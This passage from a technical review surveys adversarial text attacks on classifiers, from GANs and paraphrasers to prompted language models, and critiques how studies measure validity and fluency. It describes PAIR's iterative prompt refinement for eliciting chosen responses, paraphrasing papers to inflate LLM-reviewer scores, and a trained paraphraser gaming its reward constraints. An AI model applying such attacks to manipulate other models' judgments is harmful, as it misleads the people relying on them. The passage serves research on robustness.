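Invalid examples distort security tests. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 classifiers from Hugging Face against six attacks, including the GAN attack of Zhao and colleagues. It ran the attacks using OpenAttack on 100 texts from each of four review datasets. The average flip rate was 52.7%, and rates for individual classifiers ranged from 30% to 78%. TextFooler and PWWS succeeded most often, and the GAN was among the weaker attacks.

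They counted any incorrect prediction as a success and reported no human check of the labels. If 72% of those flips had kept their label, as in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the average would fall to about 38%. If the text also had to pass as human writing, the average would be at most 21%. These figures are only illustrative, because the two studies share just two attacks, TextFooler and PWWS.

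The choice of classifiers raises another doubt. Judging by their names, they include a hate-speech detector for tweets, two suicide-risk models and a Japanese sentiment classifier, but all four datasets contain English product or film reviews. It's hard to say what the correct output of a hate-speech detector would be for a film review.

Qin and colleagues take the GAN's low success rate to mean that the classifiers resist it better. But if they used OpenAttack's default mode, which only reconstructs the text with added noise, the rate is weak evidence of how well the classifiers would resist a real search for adversarial examples.

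Invalid examples can also make a weakness look widespread. Qin and colleagues found that, on average, 79% of the texts that successfully attacked one classifier also succeeded against a version fine-tuned from it, and they conclude that fine-tuning passes on vulnerabilities. Some of these shared vulnerabilities may be real. But if an attack actually turns a positive review negative, every accurate classifier should change its answer, so the attack would seem to transfer even without a shared weakness.

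*Elephant in the Room* reports a similar pattern. Among rewrites made to fool other classifiers, TYC's fooled BERT most often and TextFooler's least often. People also rated TYC's rewrites worst for content and fluency, so more of them may have fooled BERT because their correct label had changed. Xu and colleagues suggest instead that TextFooler's rewrites transfer less because it changes only enough words to push a text just past one classifier's boundary. Without human labels for the texts that transferred, either explanation could be right.

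### Wrong labels in training

Invalid examples are also harmful as training data, because attacked texts normally keep their original labels. Morris and colleagues trained BERT on examples from the loose and strict versions of TextFooler. The 7,382 examples from the loose version lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary film reviews, while the 825 from the strict version raised it slightly. Neither set made the classifier significantly harder to attack.

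Sinha and colleagues tested whether artificial attacks help against attacks that people write, which is closer to actual use. They used Adversarial NLI, which has three rounds of human attacks. They started with a BERT classifier trained on ordinary inference data and the 16,900 attacks from the first round, then added examples from different generators to the training data. The table gives accuracy on human attacks, where random guessing among the three labels would score 33%.

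| Added training examples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| CT-GAN | 26.8% | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| Direct imitation of ordinary data | 22.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| Direct imitation of human attacks | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Steered imitation of human attacks | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

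Direct imitation trains a language model to write a hypothesis from a premise and a label, using the human attacks as examples. Steered imitation adds a small classifier that steers each word towards the intended label. It mostly recombines phrases from earlier attacks. Both methods improved accuracy on all three rounds, although the generators had learned only from the first round.

CT-GAN's examples cut accuracy on the first round by 17 points. Sinha and colleagues suspect that its copied sentences teach the classifier not to recognise entailment even when the premise states the hypothesis outright. But TextFooler, which doesn't use a GAN, lowered accuracy slightly more, so this result doesn't show that the problem is specific to GANs either.

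The researchers labelled 100 examples from each of three methods themselves and found correct labels for 78% of the steered imitations, 51% of TextFooler's rewrites and 39% of the direct imitations. Wrong labels don't fully explain how useful the examples were, since direct imitation was still far more useful than TextFooler. The source of the examples mattered more, since direct imitation did harm when it imitated ordinary inference data instead of human attacks. The type of error may matter too, because scattered wrong labels partly cancel out over many examples, while CT-GAN's copying repeats the same error.

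TextFooler's 51% is also lower than the 86% of labels it kept in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. The raters and rules differed, and so did the task. Changing a name or job title hardly affects the sentiment of a review, but it can change the answer in an inference task. For example, TextFooler changed a film's director, Hira Singh Khatri, to its "headmaster", Hira Seng Khatri, so the premise no longer supports the claim. A validity rate measured on reviews therefore can't be assumed to hold for inference data.

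Imitating people lowered accuracy on ordinary inference data. On a hate-speech task, it raised the score against the latest round of human attacks only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sinha and colleagues tested the improved classifiers only on attacks that people had written against earlier models, so new attackers might find other weaknesses.

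## Do paraphrase-based attacks produce better examples?

A paraphrase-based attack takes its candidates from a model, or a set of rules, made to restate a sentence with the same meaning. This should help it avoid many of the invalid rewrites that GANs produce, because a GAN's discriminator learns only what real text looks like. Human tests don't clearly confirm this advantage, since published validity rates for these attacks run from about a third of outputs to almost all of them, and the best GAN result, 75%, falls inside that range. Training a paraphraser to fool the victim model also restores the incentive to change the true label.

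### What a paraphraser learns

A paraphraser trains on pairs of sentences with the same meaning. For a pair $(s_1, s_2)$, training minimises

$$-\log p(s_2 \mid s_1),$$

which raises the probability of writing $s_2$ when given $s_1$. If the pair is "the movie is great" and "the film is great", any probability that the model gives to "the movie is awful" raises the loss, because it leaves less for the correct answer. A basic GAN's discriminator has no such reason to reject that sentence.

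Many paraphrase attacks use the victim model only to choose among finished rewrites. Zhao and colleagues' latent-space search does the same, so the paraphraser's advantage comes from its training pairs, not from how the attack uses the victim model.

Selecting rewrites that flip the victim's prediction still favours those whose true label has changed. Suppose the victim has a 5% error rate and a paraphraser changes the true label in only 2% of its rewrites. Then 28% of the flips would still be invalid, by the earlier formula. If the generator changed 30% of the labels, 89% of the flips would be invalid. An attack that leaves the paraphraser fixed at least can't train it to change labels more often.

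### Two attacks from 2018

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, built a paraphraser called SCPN that changes a sentence's grammatical structure. They created more than 50 million training pairs by back-translation. They took a large collection of Czech sentences with known English translations and used a program to translate the Czech into English again, which gave them two English versions of each sentence. They then labelled the sentences' grammatical structure with a parser, so the network could learn to write a paraphrase with a requested structure.

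During an attack, the user supplies only a template, such as "a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase". A second network expands the template into a full grammatical tree, and SCPN generates a sentence to fit the tree. A filter removes outputs that share too few words with the original or whose embeddings are too far from the original's.

Crowd workers rated 100 of the remaining paraphrases, with three ratings each. They rated 62% as grammatical paraphrases, 19% as ungrammatical paraphrases and 18% as not paraphrases. Ordinary back-translation scored 65%, 17% and 18%, so SCPN was about as reliable as the kind of system that produced its training data. Some failures came from templates that didn't suit the sentence. For example, "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" became "look at the time the thief comes". The rated paraphrases had not yet been narrowed down to those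 that fooled a victim model.

Iyyer and colleagues generated paraphrases of each sentence from ten random templates and counted the sentence as broken if the victim model misclassified at least one of them. SCPN broke many more sentences than ten back-translations did, on both film reviews and an entailment task, and the researchers conclude that SCPN produces far more valid adversarial examples. But making ten attempts alone raises the share of broken sentences. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of fooling the model, the attack would break about 40% of sentences.

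Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, put equal meaning into the definition of success. A rewrite $x'$ counts only if

$$\mathrm{SemEq}(x, x') = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq f(x),$$

where SemEq is 1 for sentences with the same meaning and 0 otherwise. Their system translates a sentence into Portuguese and French and back again, and scores each result by how probable it is as a paraphrase. They set the minimum score using crowd workers' judgments of equivalence. They also point out that closeness in a GAN's latent space doesn't guarantee equal meaning.

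The test used 100 correctly classified examples from each of two tasks, sentiment analysis and answering questions about images. Three workers also tried to rewrite each example to change the model's prediction, with ten attempts and immediate feedback on whether it had changed. At least ten other people then rated how well each chosen rewrite kept the original meaning, from 1 to 5, and a median of 4 counted as equivalent. The table shows how often the rewrite both changed the prediction and kept the meaning.

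| Source of the rewrite | Questions about images | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 36% | 26% |
| People | 34% | 25% |
| Software, with a person choosing from its top five | 45% | 33% |

These rates are low partly because they include failed attempts. A flip rate of 90% with 30% validity would give 27% on the same measure. The software matched people while making much smaller edits, averaging 9 characters on sentiment compared with 43 for people. The third row shows that a good rewrite was often available even when the automatic score ranked a worse one higher.

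The victim models were also fairly weak. The sentiment classifier got 22% of ordinary validation examples wrong, and the image model got 44% wrong. Weak models make more genuine errors for an attack to find, so the same paraphraser would probably produce a smaller share of valid flips against a stronger model.

Ribeiro and colleagues then turned successful rewrites into general replacement rules. Changing "color" to "colour" in questions about images flipped 2.2% of the previously correct answers, including one from "pink" to "green". Changing "movie" to "film" flipped 2% of the sentiment predictions. These are clear errors, since neither change affects the right answer. However, experts accepted only about 17 of 20 sentiment rules as preserving meaning, and fewer than 9 of 20 rules for questions about images.

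Retraining the sentiment classifier on examples made with the accepted rules lowered its error rate on rewritten text from 12.6% to 3.4%, with no significant change in its ordinary accuracy. This result is better than those of several training experiments that used invalid examples, but the classifier was tested on the same rules it was trained on.

### Fluency is not guaranteed

SCPN did badly in the later comparison by Kassem and Saad. Its average perplexity was between 555 and 568, depending on the victim model. It was above 400 on four of the five datasets and between 343 and 383 on the fifth, AG News. A classifier trained to recognise acceptable English accepted only about half of SCPN's outputs overall and 29% of those on AG News. Xu, Zhong and colleagues also remark that a pretrained paraphraser did poorly on Yelp reviews.

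The comparison itself may explain part of this. Kassem and Saad removed punctuation and capital letters from all the text, which tends to raise perplexity for every method. They also chose SCPN's output from ten templates using their own rule, which favoured confusing the victim and mutual entailment but not fluency. Even so, the figures show that training on paraphrases doesn't ensure fluent output on unfamiliar text. Perplexity can also mean little by itself, since SCPN had its lowest perplexity on the dataset where the classifier accepted the fewest sentences.

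### Training a paraphraser to fool the victim

Roth and colleagues start with a pretrained paraphraser based on T5, a widely used text-to-text model, and train it further by policy gradient. The reward depends on how much the rewrite lowers the victim's confidence in the original label $y$:

$$V = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x'), \qquad r = \delta \cdot \max\big(0, \min(10,\, 35V)\big).$$

The factor $\delta$ is 1 if the rewrite passes every constraint and 0 otherwise. The constraints include the contradiction, similarity and acceptability checks described earlier. The reward stops growing once the victim's confidence has fallen by 0.29, which removes the usual victim loss's incentive to keep making a review more strongly negative.

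A penalty discourages drift from the original paraphraser. It is 0.4 times the average, over the words of the rewrite, of

$$\log \pi(\text{word}) - \log \rho(\text{word}),$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model's probability and $\rho$ the original model's. Suppose the original model gave each word of a rewrite a probability of 0.01 and the trained model gives it 0.9. The penalty would be about 1.8, while the reward can reach 10. A generator can therefore drift a long way and still come out ahead, which leaves most of the work to the constraints.

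The generator got around those constraints in many ways. It inserted telephone numbers, repeated "and" until it reached the maximum length, and swapped some words for French ones. It also softened reviews by adding contrast words such as "although" and "nonetheless". Roth and colleagues banned rewrites that add such words at the start or end, but the trained model still added "but there is something" to the end of a complaint about a film's "unlikable characters". This softens the complaint in much the same way without using a banned word.

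The attack was tested on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and on financial news from Financial PhraseBank, whose labels are positive, neutral and negative. The generator wrote 48 rewrites of each text, and the attack succeeded if at least one of them changed the victim model's prediction and met the constraints. The rival attacks had to meet the same constraints.

| Attack | Rotten Tomatoes | Financial PhraseBank | Queries to the victim per text |
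|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser before victim training | 14.5% | 11.3% | 48 |
| Paraphraser after victim training | 85.5% | 88.1% | 48 |
| TextFooler | 67.7% | 50.9% | 52 to 72 |
| Strongest word-editing attack | 93.9% | 91.2% | 976 to 1,331 |

The first two rows use beam search, which keeps the most probable rewrites. Other ways of sampling raised the untrained paraphraser's success to as much as 30.6% and 21.4%. For the trained model, the paper's tables give the figures above, but its text gives 61.9% and 82.0% as the highest rates.

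The constraints did not stop the generator from changing labels. In the human test mentioned earlier, the trained paraphraser kept only 59% of the labels, compared with 50% for the strongest word-editing attack. The test covered 41 financial sentences, and three of the paper's co-authors judged the rewrites without knowing which method had produced them. One of the paraphraser's rewrites changed a company that "will reduce a maximum of ten jobs" to one that "has succeeded in reducing a maximum of ten jobs", which an investor could reasonably read as better news.

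The drop from 100% to 59% probably overstates the effect of training. The untrained paraphraser's 100% covers only the 18 of 41 sentences on which it fooled the victim. The other 23 may have been harder to attack without changing their meaning.

Training may still have increased the number of valid examples. The human test used a version of beam search that encourages variety. With this search, the trained model succeeded on about 80% of the financial texts and the untrained one on 13%. Multiplying each rate by the share of labels kept gives about 47% for the trained model and 13% for the untrained one. The same calculation gives 46% for the strongest word-editing attack, so the trained paraphraser's advantage over it is speed. These are rough estimates because the label figures come from a small, selected sample.

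The trained model also reused certain phrases across many originals, a mild form of the narrowing seen in mode collapse. Roth and colleagues would prefer rewrites tailored to each sentence, because a tester learns less about the victim model from a stock phrase that affects sentiment.

### Entailment as part of the reward

Kassem and Saad also train a paraphraser against the victim, but they add a score for equal meaning directly to the reward. Their generator, TPRL, is a version of T5 trained first on about 77,000 paraphrase pairs. They had cut a collection of more than 560,000 pairs to about 96,000, removing those that shared too many words or differed too much in meaning, and they kept about 19,000 of the remaining pairs for validation and testing. The reward is

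$$r = 0.5\,\big(1 - p(y \mid x^*)\big) + 0.5\,\mathrm{MI}(x, x^*),$$

where MI is the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions. A drift penalty with a weight of 0.2 is then subtracted.

Some invented cases show what this reward encourages.

| Rewrite | Victim's probability for the original label | MI | Reward before the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, victim still correct | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.525 |
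| Same meaning, victim fooled | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Entailment in one direction only, prediction flipped | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.725 |
| Opposite meaning, victim correctly changes its answer | 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.475 |

Reversing the meaning earns slightly less reward than preserving it, so the entailment score removes the simplest way to get the reward. But a partial change of meaning that flips the prediction earns more than a faithful paraphrase that doesn't, so the generator can still increase its reward by dropping or adding a detail that affects the label. Under Roth and colleagues' reward, by contrast, a rewrite that fails a constraint earns nothing, and one that barely passes can earn the full amount. With either reward, the generator can also learn to exploit the inference model's mistakes.

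The experiments used five datasets, including film reviews, news topics and offensive tweets, and five victim models from the BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa families. TPRL's rewrites reduced the victims' accuracy to 35–42%. When the same paraphraser was not trained against the victims, their accuracy was 63–90%. StyleAdv, which rewrites text in styles such as poetry or the Bible, was stronger than TPRL against four of the five victims.

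Automatic scores suggest that training against the victim model did little harm. TPRL averaged about 90% on mutual entailment, which was part of its reward, and 86% to 87% on acceptable English. Both scores are close to the untrained paraphraser's on most victims.

Three human annotators judged whether each rewrite of a film-review sentence was valid, and the majority decided. By this measure, 72% of TPRL's rewrites were valid, compared with 51.5% of SCPN's and 32.2% of StyleAdv's. With only 31 to 36 rewrites per method, TPRL's lead over SCPN could be chance, but its lead over StyleAdv probably isn't. GPT-3.5 also rated 100 rewrites from each method for similarity to the original. It gave 4 or 5 out of 5 to 52% of TPRL's rewrites and 45% of SCPN's, a much smaller gap.

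The paper's main text describes the annotators' task as judging whether the sentiment matched, but the instructions in its appendix ask whether the meaning is fully or partly the same. The 72% could therefore measure either matching labels or at least partly matching meaning. The test also left out the untrained paraphraser, so it can't show how many labels changed because of the victim reward.

In one printed example, a review says that *The Bourne Identity* "proves that a fresh take is always possible", which TPRL changes to "proves that you dont need to reinvent the wheel". Both versions are praise, but the original praises the film for being fresh, while TPRL's version suggests that it didn't have to be.

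### Changing a detail that shouldn't affect the label

CAT-Gen, by Wang and colleagues, changes an attribute that should have no effect on the label, such as the kind of product in a review. A positive review of a knife, for example, should stay positive when it is rewritten to praise a telephone case. Because these rewrites change the meaning by design, most of them would fail a mutual entailment check.

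An encoder and decoder first learn to copy reviews. A separate classifier, trained to recognise ten product categories, then guides the decoder towards a new category. Gumbel-softmax lets gradients pass through the decoder's word choices, but Wang and colleagues report that it made training unstable and sometimes led the decoder to repeat its input. For the attack, the system rewrites the review for each of the nine other categories, and only then uses the victim model, to pick the rewrite with the highest loss on the original label.

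CAT-Gen's outputs shared fewer word sequences with the originals than those of TextFooler or the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. CAT-Gen's outputs also had lower perplexity than either rival's under two language models, scoring 730 and 869. Under a third, CAT-Gen scored 359 and TextFooler 337, so the fluency advantage depends on which language model is used to measure it.

Wang and colleagues assume that the label stays the same, but their printed examples give reason to doubt this. One positive review reads "only switched because i got tired of the same old knife". The rewrite, "only problem because i got tired of the same old kindle", mentions a problem that the original didn't. The category classifier can't detect this change because the sentence fits its new category.

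The same doubt applies to Wang and colleagues' conclusion that CAT-Gen's attacks are more robust than TextFooler's. They collected examples that fooled one classifier and then trained a new copy of it. The new copy got 49.3% of CAT-Gen's examples right, compared with 84.7% of TextFooler's. CAT-Gen's attacks may be more robust, but real changes of sentiment could also explain the difference, as with the transferred attacks discussed earlier. Adding CAT-Gen examples to the training data raised accuracy on further CAT-Gen examples to 92.5%, but part of that gain could come from learning wrong labels.

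### Fluency, similarity and the flip in one score

Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2022), in *R&R*, don't train a generator against the victim at all. (This Xu is not the first author of *Elephant in the Room*.) Their attack, rewrite-and-rollback, edits one sentence at a time. It hides about three neighbouring words, and BERT suggests replacements, with extra weight for words that bring the sentence closer to the original meaning. The attack then gives the new sentence $u$ a score with three parts:

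$$\begin{aligned} C(u) ={}& 5\min\!\Big(1 - \tfrac{\mathrm{ppl}(u)}{\mathrm{ppl}(x)},\, 0\Big) + 20\min\big(\mathrm{sim}(u,x) - 0.95,\, 0\big) \\ &+ 2\min\!\Big(\max_{y' \neq y}\log p(y' \mid u) - \log p(y \mid u),\, 0\Big). \end{aligned}$$

The parts penalise higher perplexity, similarity below 0.95 and a victim model that still predicts the original label. None can rise above zero, so the attack gains nothing by shifting the victim's prediction further once the label has changed.

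An unedited sentence that the victim labels correctly with 90% confidence in a two-class task scores −4.4, all from the third part. An edit that flips the prediction but doubles the perplexity lowers the score to −5. The search always accepts an edit that raises the score, and accepts one that lowers it with probability $e^{\Delta C}$, where $\Delta C$ is the change in score, so it accepts this edit about 55% of the time. Accepting some worse edits lets the search reach combinations of edits that work only together. Every ten steps, the rollback restores original words in sentences that already fool the victim, as long as the victim stays fooled.

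On film reviews, this kept the average log perplexity at 5.36, compared with 5.27 for unaltered test reviews and 5.92 for TextFooler's rewrites. Crowd workers then judged 100 rewrites per method, with two workers for each task. To assess the label, they scored each rewrite 1 if it belonged to the original class, 0.5 if they weren't sure and 0 if it didn't.

| Data | Flip rate of rewrite-and-rollback on BERT | Its label score | TextFooler's label score | Label score of CLARE |
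|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 54.1% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews | 63.4% | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Question types | 10.8% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hate speech | 55.3% | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.81 |

The flip rates count only rewrites with a similarity above 0.95. TextFooler and CLARE had lower flip rates under this limit on every dataset. The label scores are more mixed, since TextFooler kept the label better on film reviews and CLARE did on hate speech. A label score of 0.76 could also mean that as few as 52% of the rewrites clearly kept their label, if many answers were "not sure".

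Workers also rated similarity in meaning on a five-point scale. Rewrite-and-rollback averaged 4.12 on news but between 3.48 and 3.81 elsewhere, below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues require. In one example, "What is die-casting?" became "What is the technique of die-casting?", and the victim model changed its answer from description to entity. The entity class in this dataset includes techniques, so the new answer is defensible. An automatic similarity score can't detect that an added phrase has moved a question into another class.

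### Prompting a language model

A language model that follows instructions can supply rewrites without new training. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023, a different team from the one behind CAT-Gen) describes an early version, LLM-Attack, which asks only for synonyms. The attack finds the words that most affect the victim model's prediction and asks ChatGLM-Pro for 15 replacements that fit the sentence. It leaves names and pronouns unchanged and rejects rewrites that fall below a similarity threshold.

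The attack flipped the classifier's predictions on 25.5% of short film reviews, 53.7% of long ones and 42.3% of Yelp reviews. Two evaluators agreed with the true label on 89.1% of the rewrites, almost the same as the 90.2% for the originals, and suspected only 13.0% of the rewrites of being computer-altered. Under the same constraints, TextFooler flipped more predictions on all three datasets, but its label agreement was 78.3% and the evaluators suspected 56.5% of its texts. The percentages are consistent with 92 judgments per method, or 46 texts read by both evaluators, so the test may have been small.

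Recent attacks rewrite whole texts. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) paraphrases research papers to raise the scores they get from a language model acting as a reviewer. Human annotators rated its abstracts about as natural and as close in meaning to the originals as ordinary paraphrases. They also rated text from PAIR, a method in which one language model keeps refining a prompt until another produces a chosen response. They found this text moderately natural, but it did not preserve the meaning. A fluent generator can therefore still produce invalid rewrites if the attack does little to keep them close to the original.

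*SPARTA* (2025) again searches a latent space, this time with a text autoencoder and a paraphrase detector built on the language model Qwen3. It attacks models that find the part of an image that a sentence describes. The researchers tested the detector on 310 pairs from *SPARTA* and rival attacks, which they labelled by hand. The detector missed few real paraphrases but accepted many pairs that weren't paraphrases. Most of its errors were among the pairs it had given the top score of 5. PAIR was a problem here too, because some of its rewrites were so long and abstract that they resembled riddles.

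An automatic check therefore can't replace human judgment, even when the generator writes well. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses several cooperating language models to attack another one acting as a classifier. Its definition of an adversarial example requires that the meaning be preserved, but a person or a program still has to judge whether it was.

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), three language models each had up to ten attempts to paraphrase a statement so that a classifier's prediction changed. Each new prompt included the earlier attempts and the classifier's responses, so the model could adjust its approach without any change to its weights. Human raters checked the rewrites, and the researchers excluded none as a result, but a study can keep rewrites that its raters scored poorly, so the lack of exclusions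 doesn't show how many were valid. The clearest recent validity rate is still the 90.2% of verdicts preserved in the persuasion attacks on fact-checkers, but it covers only the fifteen techniques that had already passed a validity test.

Feedback from the classifier can bring back the incentive to change the label, even in a prompted attack. If the prompt includes the result that a faithful paraphrase failed to fool the classifier, the model may produce a less faithful one next. Comparing human labels for the first and last attempts would measure this effect.

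### The figures side by side

An asterisk in the table marks a figure that measures something different from its column heading or depends on an unclear question. The unmarked figures also come from different victim models, datasets and raters, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Training signal | Flip rate | Fluency | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN with latent-space search | Reconstruction and a critic; victim selects | Search continues until a flip* | 78% to 86% judged grammatical | 58% to 81% judged similar* |
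| GAN with a discriminator per class | Reconstruction, discriminators and victim loss | 90% to 94% | Printed perplexity 2.8 to 2.9* | 73% to 75% |
| SCPN, as tested by Kassem and Saad | Back-translated pairs; victim selects | Victim still 69% to 96% accurate* | Perplexity 555 to 568 | 51.5%* |
| Translation-based paraphrases of Ribeiro and colleagues | Translated sentence pairs; victim selects | Included in validity* | Not reported separately | 26% to 36% of all attempts* |
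| Paraphraser of Roth and colleagues | Paraphrase pairs, then a victim reward with constraints | About 80%, counting any of 48 rewrites* | Must pass an automatic check* | 59% |
| TPRL | Paraphrase pairs, then victim and entailment rewards | Victim still 35% to 42% accurate* | Perplexity 303 to 493 | 72%* |
| CAT-Gen | Reconstruction and a category classifier; victim selects | Half of the successful examples still fool a retrained victim* | Perplexity 359 to 869 | Label assumed unchanged* |
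| Rewrite-and-rollback | No training against the victim; a score guides each edit | 11% to 63% at similarity above 0.95 | 3.1 to 3.9 out of 5 | Label score 0.76 to 0.99* |
| LLM-Attack | Prompted synonyms; victim selects | 26% to 54% | 13% suspected as altered* | 89% |
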